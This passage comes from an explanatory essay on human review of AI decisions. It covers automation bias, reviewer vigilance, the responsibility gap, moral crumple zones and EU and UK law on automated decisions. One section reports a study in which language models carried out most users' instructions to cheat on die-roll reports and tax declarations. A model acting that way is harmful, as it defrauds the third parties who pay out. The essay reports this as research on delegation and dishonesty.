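Reviewers may catch fewer errors for two main reasons. They may lose sensitivity, which means they get worse at telling errors from correct outputs, or they may raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they want before they call something an error. A higher criterion also leads them to overturn fewer correct outputs, so it does less damage than a loss of sensitivity.

Giving reviewers something to do won't necessarily keep them alert. Requiring operators to keep a log was a classic method, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A checkbox marked "I have reviewed this output" probably works no better.

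Even a fresh reviewer misses more errors when errors are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched for a target that appeared in either 50 per cent or 1 per cent of trials. They missed 7 per cent of the common targets and 30 per cent of the rare ones. Professionals show this low-prevalence effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in both kinds of work at well below 1 per cent.

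The effect means that reviewers miss a larger share of an AI's errors as the AI makes fewer of them. With Wolfe's miss rates, a reviewer of 1,000 outputs would catch 465 of 500 errors if half the outputs were wrong, but only 7 of 10 if 1 per cent were. Those rates come from image search, so they won't apply exactly to every kind of review, such as reading a contract. The cause may well be the same, though, since *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most such misses to drifting attention. Intrinsic motivation, wanting to do a task for its own sake, reduces the effect, so reviewers who enjoy the work may catch more errors.

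### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to follow wrong advice and, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes, to miss problems the machine didn't flag. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described how it begins: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up radiologists' trust before giving them wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did better,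 but their share still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent did so, and that doctors scored significantly lower when errors had been planted in ChatGPT's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

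The evidence for automation bias is weaker for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. Studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias, or none. In the real-world trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of its errors they would have caught.

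Deferring to the AI can also be sensible. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 98 per cent of the time, a reviewer alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 116 times, and the AI will be right in 98 of those. Always overruling the AI when they disagree would lower accuracy to 90 per cent, while always deferring would catch none of its errors. To improve on the AI, the reviewer has to recognise at least some of the other 18 cases, which requires knowing something about when the AI goes wrong.

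### Losing the knowledge needed to judge

The knowledge a reviewer needs to catch errors comes largely from doing the task. Bainbridge observed that people more easily recall what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching doesn't replace this. Operators who used to run a plant by hand can supervise its automatic controls for years using their old skills, but their successors never acquire those skills. Human reviewers may therefore catch more errors in an early trial than under the same arrangement ten years later.

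Most of the research behind this concern is about pilots and plant operators. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 human-factors papers to see what might apply in offices, and concluded that when automation succeeds, people can lose their knowledge of a process through inactivity. They did not test this theory. Choudhuri and colleagues similarly worry that software developers may have to "rubber-stamp" work they can no longer evaluate.

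The coding experiment shows why the loss would matter. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that a reviewer needs to be good at the task itself and that familiarity with the tool doesn't make up for a lack of that skill.

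### More automation, better routine work and worse recovery

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments used different measures, so the researchers ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and correlated that ranking with people's results. A correlation of 1 means more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 means it always went with a lower one.

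The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, while the automation worked, and −0.34 for performance when the automation broke down completely and people had to take over. For situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system was doing, it was −0.29. The situation awareness measure counted cases in which people followed wrong advice or overlooked a failure, so it comes closest to a catch rate. Its results were inconsistent, with five of the 11 experiments that measured it finding a decline, four finding no effect and two finding an improvement.

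The trade-off was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, though not all six measured both. In the kettle example, this is the step from an AI that reports a cracked lid to one that recommends a refund. Both are still decision support, so a person can apparently start to become less able to take over a task well before the AI does any of it.

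Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, mostly in simulated control tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex systems, which they think are fundamentally different from simple ones. The direction of the trade-off is probably more reliable than its size. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that no medium level of automation avoids the trade-off, but that people who may have to take over should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions.

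### People, AI and the two together

A reviewer can also make the AI's results worse by overturning correct answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Across 370 measured effects, the combination did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by an average of 0.23 standard deviations.

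| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks studied by the same research team illustrate the last two rows. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. So for every 100 reviews, people introduced four more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

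Most of these experiments predate current language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 effects. People working with AI again did better than people working without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. But a person and an AI together again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI by itself, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The later analysis therefore supports the earlier one, but with less evidence than the number of papers suggests.

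*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained little of its advantage.

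Other studies, by contrast, found that people can improve on the AI's accuracy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with the language model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which got 71 per cent of the questions right. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve, so they weren't just copying its answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems beat groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI make different errors. A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may lose much of that advantage, since they are then likely to make the same errors.

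GPT-4o is now an old model. As AI systems improve, AI alone will outperform a person alone on more tasks, and on tasks like these the average reviewer has made the results worse.

### Remedies and their costs

Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's is one way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, though they can still change a correct answer afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent, and then saw an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

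A reviewer who judges first has to do the whole task. That makes no sense for a $5 invoice error. In the medication example, even if the cost of a review rose from $40 to $100, the average cost per case would be about $310 at an 80 per cent catch rate, well below the $600 for a doctor without AI.

A firm can plant known errors in the queue to measure the catch rate and keep reviewers alert. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 50 and 70 per cent of all errors of that kind. Keeping reviewers alert is harder than measuring their catch rate. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a search task, including having people work in pairs and slowing them down, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. The bursts also raised false alarms, which in a review means overturning more correct outputs. Bainbridge warned against artificially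 raising a machine's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, so a firm should probably tell reviewers that some errors are tests.

Seeing an agent fail may keep reviewers alert only briefly. In the coding experiment, people who had just seen the agent fail visibly caught the hidden defect in half of the next tasks. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single good result may be enough to restore misplaced trust.

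Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on individual cases in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. However, errors were far more common than in ordinary work, and a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors more likely to accept it.

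Explanations from the AI help less reliably. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out, but can increase it otherwise. If the AI quotes the relevant line of the returns policy, the employee can look it up, whereas a fluent paragraph of reasoning may only sound convincing.

Sending people only the doubtful cases reduces their workload and makes errors more common in what they see. Half of the 300 doubtful invoices in the earlier example were wrong, the same proportion at which Wolfe's participants missed 7 per cent. But nobody reviews the errors the AI makes confidently. A firm therefore also needs to check random samples, which include some of those errors, though sampling doesn't protect the cases left out.

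The number of cases people must review depends heavily on how well the system chooses which ones to send them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39 per cent of cases and the other 30 per cent. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss a difference of about a quarter in reviewers' wages.

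An employee who approves 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. In the coding experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of the difference is the time it takes to repair a defect, but reviewers whose quota doesn't allow the longer time will still miss many defects they would otherwise have caught. The findings on vigilance suggest keeping review stints well under half an hour. Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practising on a simulator, both of which use some of the labour the firm hoped to save.

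AI agents complicate review because a wrong step may leave no trace in the finished work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise an agent while it runs. But Bainbridge thought people couldn't effectively monitor a mostly reliable process. Stopping the agent at a few consequential steps and showing the reviewer the evidence for each seems more realistic than reviewing only the output or watching the whole run.

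### When a review protects and when it adds a signature

In the medication example, the pharmacist had to catch about 45 per cent of the AI's errors for the AI with review to beat a doctor working without AI. Participants in the coding experiment caught 28 per cent of errors in the first round, below that threshold, and 51 per cent in the second, above it.

A pharmacist is more likely to catch the AI's errors if they can compare its recommendation with information from another source, such as the patient's allergy record or a conversation with the patient. They also need enough recent practice to choose a drug themselves, and enough time to check. A pharmacist who sees only a drug, a dose and an "Approve" button will catch absurd errors but miss plausible ones, including those that could kill the patient.

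If the AI chooses drugs better than the pharmacist does, letting the pharmacist overrule any of its choices may do more harm than good. The hospital can instead ask the pharmacist to check what a person knows better, such as whether the patient can swallow tablets or has stopped taking another medicine. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That result was exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways, but it fits the results for the hotel reviews and the birds.

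A hospital can test its pharmacist's review by planting 40 plausible errors in prescriptions and removing any the pharmacist misses before they reach a patient. If the pharmacist catches 30, the review is working largely as the hospital hoped. If the pharmacist catches two, the review is barely worth the pharmacist's time, and the signature on the other prescriptions is little evidence that they are safe.

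## Why some decisions need a person who answers for them

A pharmacist who catches only two of 40 planted errors adds little to patients' safety, but a hospital might still want the pharmacist to sign off. If a patient comes to harm, the family has someone to ask and perhaps to blame. That would be a reason to keep a person involved even if the person never caught an error. The strength of this reason depends on what the hospital means by accountability, which covers the duty to explain a decision to the people it affects and, if the outcome is bad, to take blame or punishment and pay compensation.

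### Explanation, blame and compensation

After a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, compensation, explanation and criminal liability fell to different parties. One of Uber's self-driving test cars had hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. Federal accident investigators found that the software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber and instead charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone and who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

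Whoever explains a decision has to be able to find out why the system made it, and to change it if the reasons were bad. Suppose a shop refuses 500 refunds a month and 40 of those customers ask why. One employee can look into the 40 cases, as long as the system recorded what it based each refusal on. Having the employee approve all 500 refusals in advance wouldn't necessarily improve the explanations, because someone who clicks "approve" without reading learns nothing about the case.

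Blame requires that somebody did something wrong, which may have happened long before the harmful decision. A manager who installs an untested system, or ignores many complaints about it, can deserve blame for every case that follows without having seen any of them. Compensation is the least demanding because it requires only a party that the victim can identify and that has the money or insurance to pay.

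So the three need good records, someone with the power to reopen a case, and an identifiable party behind the system, but none of them needs a person in every decision. But sometimes nobody behind the system seems to deserve the blame.

### The responsibility gap

Manufacturers and operators have traditionally answered for what their machines do. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break this arrangement. People can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires some ability to predict what it will do. Those who make or operate a learning machine can't, in principle, predict its future behaviour, so they can't fairly be held responsible for it, either morally or in law. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, where machines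 cause harms that no person can fairly answer for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the gap as a matter of degree, growing as people become less able to control a technology directly or intervene in it.

Someone can be responsible for the decision to use an AI even if nobody can predict which of its decisions will be wrong. If a hospital has measured an error rate of 2 per cent in its AI's medication decisions, it can expect about 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. Whoever chose to expose patients to that risk is responsible for the choice. If the risk was worth taking and the hospital took proper care, an error may be nobody's fault, just as a patient's death may be nobody's fault when the surgeon did everything right. The family may find that hard to accept, but the same problem arises without machines.

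A more troubling gap in accountability arises when many people each contribute a little. One team chooses the training data, another sets the confidence threshold, and a manager halves the time for review. Each choice may look reasonable to the person who made it, but nobody has the job of considering them together. An organisation can prevent this by putting someone in charge in advance who must understand the whole system and can switch it off, although that person still won't take part in each decision.

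Matthias' conclusion about legal liability doesn't follow for compensation, because the law can require a party to pay for harm without finding it at fault, as it does in many countries for defective products.

### Meaningful human control

Many people in the debate over autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control", often without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for it and also began to apply them to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

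The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose the refund system rejects a valid claim because the customer took the photograph in a dark kitchen. The shop has a returns policy to compensate people who receive broken goods, and the lighting in the kitchen has nothing to do with that. The system has failed to track the shop's reasons, even if an employee approves the rejection.

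The tracing condition requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who properly understands what it can do and the moral significance of using it. In the shop, this might be the owner, who found out how often the AI makes mistakes before deciding which refunds it could pay on its own.

By this standard, having a human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient. An automatic brake that stops a car for a child can satisfy both conditions, even though nobody has time to approve its action. An employee who approves 400 refund requests a day without reading them may satisfy neither. The account doesn't specify how well the system must respond to the right reasons or how much the person must understand. Tracing an outcome to "at least one" person also isn't enough if that person is an engineer who understood the system perfectly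 but had no say in how the company used it.

### When the developer accepts liability

Developers sometimes offer to answer for a system so that nobody has to check its decisions. One example is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which tests for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it to give a result without a specialist reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the system recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in a year. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. Since 2019 the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous medical AI should do this.

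In the trial behind the authorisation, the system detected about 87 per cent of the patients who had more than a mild form of the disease. It would probably miss about 13 in 100 such patients even if everyone used it correctly. Those patients can claim against an insured company, which mostly settles the question of compensation, although a court might decide that a miss within the published error rate is nobody's fault and award them nothing.

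Liability also gives a company a reason to reduce errors. A clinic that has to pay for all the harm from its medication errors will keep a reviewer who is worth the cost and drop one who catches too few errors. The law doesn't need to require human review to reduce errors, because the company already has a reason to find out whether a reviewer helps.

But it matters which company pays. If the developer bears all the liability while the clinic pays the pharmacist, the developer has a good reason to improve the AI, but the clinic has no financial reason to check it. Liability also has little effect when victims never find out an error harmed them, or when the company would go bankrupt before it could pay them all.

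Accepting liability doesn't automatically provide the other two kinds of accountability, explanation and blame. A company can pay a patient without explaining why the system missed the disease or admitting that anyone did wrong. A regulator or a contract can require the explanation. Blame is harder to transfer, because a developer's promise to accept it doesn't make its employees guilty of something they didn't do.

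### Being judged by someone who understands

There is one argument for having a person make the decision itself, which is that people are owed a judgment by someone who can understand what the decision means to them. An official who refuses a family social housing knows what it is to need a home, can listen to something the form didn't cover, and has to face having said no. In 2019 the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made a version of this argument about the courts. They argued that in a democracy, those who pass judgment should themselves be open to judgment by others, and that a machine isn't.

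If this is right, neither generous compensation nor a better explanation is a substitute. A human signature isn't one either, because an official who approves the AI's refusal in ten seconds has understood nothing about the family.

One objection is that human officials often fail to provide this understanding either, because they have quotas, bad days and prejudices. Another is that officials may make too many mistakes. If they wrongly refuse eight in every 100 eligible families and the AI wrongly refuses five, leaving the decision with officials denies three more families in every 100 a home they were entitled to, and those families might well have preferred the machine. People may also have a stronger claim to a hearing than to a human decision. A housing office could have an official meet each family and record what they say, and then let the AI apply the rules.

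Few people mind being approved by a machine, so a natural compromise is to let the AI approve applications alone and have a person decide every refusal. This works for kettle refunds and for benefits that go to everyone who qualifies, but not when there are only 50 homes to allocate, because approving one family then means refusing another.

The argument that a person should answer for a decision is most convincing when the decision expresses a judgment about someone, as a prison sentence does, or depends on circumstances that no rule anticipated. It hardly applies to processing invoices. For decisions between these extremes, it has to be weighed against accuracy, and people who agree on the error rates may still weigh it differently.

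### The moral crumple zone

Putting a person in the loop for accountability can also make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. She found that people may assign responsibility to a human who had only limited control over the system. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, gives the examples of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber car.

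According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots responsible for the aircraft's operation throughout, and courts have consistently upheld this.

A person in this position can still be at fault. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, and investigators named her failure to do so as the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, although Uber chose this arrangement and decades of research on vigilance had shown that a lone person watching a mostly reliable system is likely to lose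 attention.

A moral crumple zone is unfair to the operator and also weakens the incentive to improve the system. A company that can blame each accident on "human error" may find it cheaper to replace the operator than to repair the software. For the same reason, a law that requires a human overseer can end up protecting the company if the overseer has no real control.

### What a reviewer needs to be fairly accountable

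It is unfair to blame people for an outcome they couldn't have prevented with reasonable effort. To prevent an AI's error, a reviewer has to look at evidence that would reveal it, recognise that the output is wrong, and stop it. Blaming the reviewer is therefore fair only if they had the independent information, time and competence that make a review effective, and the authority to reject the output in practice as well as on paper.

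A job description can give reviewers the authority to refuse a recommendation even if they don't have it in practice. If approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a form, calling a supervisor and missing a target, most reviewers will learn to approve. A hospital can find out whether its pharmacists have this authority by counting how often they refused a recommendation last year and asking what happened to those who did.

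To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence of it, time to look at that evidence, the ability to recognise the error and the ability to stop it. A serious lack of any of these is enough to let an error through, and moderate shortfalls add up. Suppose the evidence is available for 90 per cent of errors, and the reviewer has time to look at it in 60 per cent of those cases, recognises 80 per cent of the errors they look at, and stops 90 per cent of those they recognise. The catch rate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 39 per cent. A reviewer who does nothing wrong could therefore miss three errors in five. The greatest loss comes from a lack of time, and the manager decides how much time the reviewer has.

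*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) examines when deferring to a machine counts as negligence. By the reasoning in this section, a reviewer is negligent if they had all four of these things and a reason to doubt the output, but approved it anyway. If they lacked any of the four, responsibility should pass to whoever designed the job.

### Whether accountability makes people check more

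Another argument for an accountable person is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with a flight simulation in which students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an earlier experiment with the same simulation, in which half of the 80 students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

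The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of these on average, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Students with the aid still did slightly better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without it.

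*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that accountability reduced automation bias in the 2000 experiment for people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to look at the gauges. A firm that holds its reviewers accountable for how many cases they clear can't expect the same benefit.

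*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from another experiment with students. The 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, unless they were held accountable.

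Professionals didn't respond in the same way. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held pilots accountable in a simulator, but this made no significant difference. Pilots already answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's instruction probably added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable.

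Kupfer and colleagues tested a warning much like one an employer might give. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that rated each one. The dashboard misjudged three applicants in each of two rounds. The researchers told one group that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the dashboard's assessment. They also told this group that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. They told another group that systems like this make errors.

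The group that received the legal warning felt more responsible than the group that received neither message (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), but didn't check significantly more. In the first round, people with the legal warning opened an average of 10.5 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with 8.3 for the group that received neither message and 15.2 for those who knew about the errors. All three groups chose about equally well. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect, but the result suggests that telling people they are responsible does little unless they also know what might go wrong, as the students in the flight simulation did.

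*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, six in all, with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees. People with little accountability for monitoring the AI's output more often failed to check it and confirmed false information. The effect was greater when the task was complex or the workload was high. Accountability for the final result made people who had stopped checking less likely to act on the AI's errors.

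Accountability usually helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks, according to a review by Lerner and Tetlock cited in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019). An investigation after an accident comes too late to make anyone more careful about that case. And if reviewers know that the manager likes the AI, agreeing with it is the easiest decision to justify.

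Accountability can also make reviewers' decisions worse by giving them a reason to protect themselves. If a hospital excuses pharmacists who followed a wrong recommendation but disciplines those who overruled a correct one, a cautious pharmacist will approve everything. Under the opposite policy, the same pharmacist will overturn too many good recommendations. To avoid both problems, the hospital has to treat each kind of mistake in proportion to the harm it does to patients.

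### Delegation and dishonesty

The AI errors discussed so far were accidents, but an AI can also do harm because the person in charge wanted the benefits of something dishonest without having to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Each of 597 participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, and their pay depended on the numbers reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Accurate reports paid 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

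Some people reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple computer program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | What cheating involved | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entering a false number | 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | Writing a rule such as "if the roll is 3, report 6" | About 75% |
| By choosing data to train the program | Choosing examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
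| By setting a goal for the program | Moving a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results for that half were almost the same.

The dial probably exaggerates the difference, because only its most extreme setting counted as honest, and someone who chose the middle may have considered it a reasonable compromise. However, the main results held when the researchers measured how much people inflated the reports, and when they relabeled the dial. The researchers explain that people avoid cheating partly so as not to see themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them profit without spelling out what the program should do.

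In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The die-rolling task showed no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a task about declaring income for tax, people wanted the AI to declare 83 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85 per cent. The format of the instruction therefore seems to matter much more than whether a machine or a person receives it.

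Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money, while the language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. In the die-rolling task, a general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

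The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are all old now, and current models may refuse more or less often. The results in the table don't depend on any model's age, because the programs in those experiments only did simple arithmetic.

The findings suggest that a shop owner who would never tell an employee to reject valid claims might still tell an AI agent to cut the cost of refunds by 20 per cent. If the agent then rejects valid claims, the owner can say that nobody asked it to. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make this excuse easy. The shop could require the owner to write down the grounds on which the agent may refuse a refund, and keep those instructions on file. Anyone investigating a complaint could then trace the refusals to the person who wanted them.

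The human agents' refusals are also a reason to keep people involved, apart from the risk of accidental errors. An employee who handles a shop's refunds may notice that the shop is cheating its customers and refuse to take part. This protects customers only if the employee reads the claims and can refuse without losing their job.

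## Where the law requires a person to decide

Legislators have turned some of these reasons for involving people into legal duties. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions that seriously affect people, and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the British version of that rule. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. California's SB 1120, like laws in several other US states, prevents health insurers from letting software refuse to cover treatment on medical grounds.

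| Law | What brings a task under the rule | What the rule requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A legal or similarly significant effect on someone | Real human involvement, unless an exception applies | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| UK Act, section 80 | The same effects, with stricter limits for sensitive data | For most decisions, human intervention if the affected person wants it | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
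| AI Act, Article 14 | Use in a listed area or in certain products | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care on medical grounds | A decision by a licensed clinician | In force since 1 January 2025 |

All four rules depend on the stakes in some form. None depends on whether people enjoy the work, and none makes an exception for systems that make fewer errors than people do.

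### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Coding an invoice has no such effect on anyone. Refusing a $60 refund probably doesn't either, although a customer could argue that it affects a legal right.

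An organisation may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

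In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". They count a person's involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view in 2023, when it found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was little more than symbolic. The employee who approves 400 refunds a day without reading them would probably fail this test too. But a reviewer who studies every case carefully and still misses most of the errors would pass, because the test concerns the person's involvement, not how many errors they catch.

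### A score that settles the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit information company. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

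The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave OQ without an explanation from anyone. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA had no duty under these rules to explain how it produced the score, and the lender couldn't explain because it didn't know.

The CJEU treated the score itself as the decision. The court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Producing a score therefore falls under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer, carry out or end a contract.

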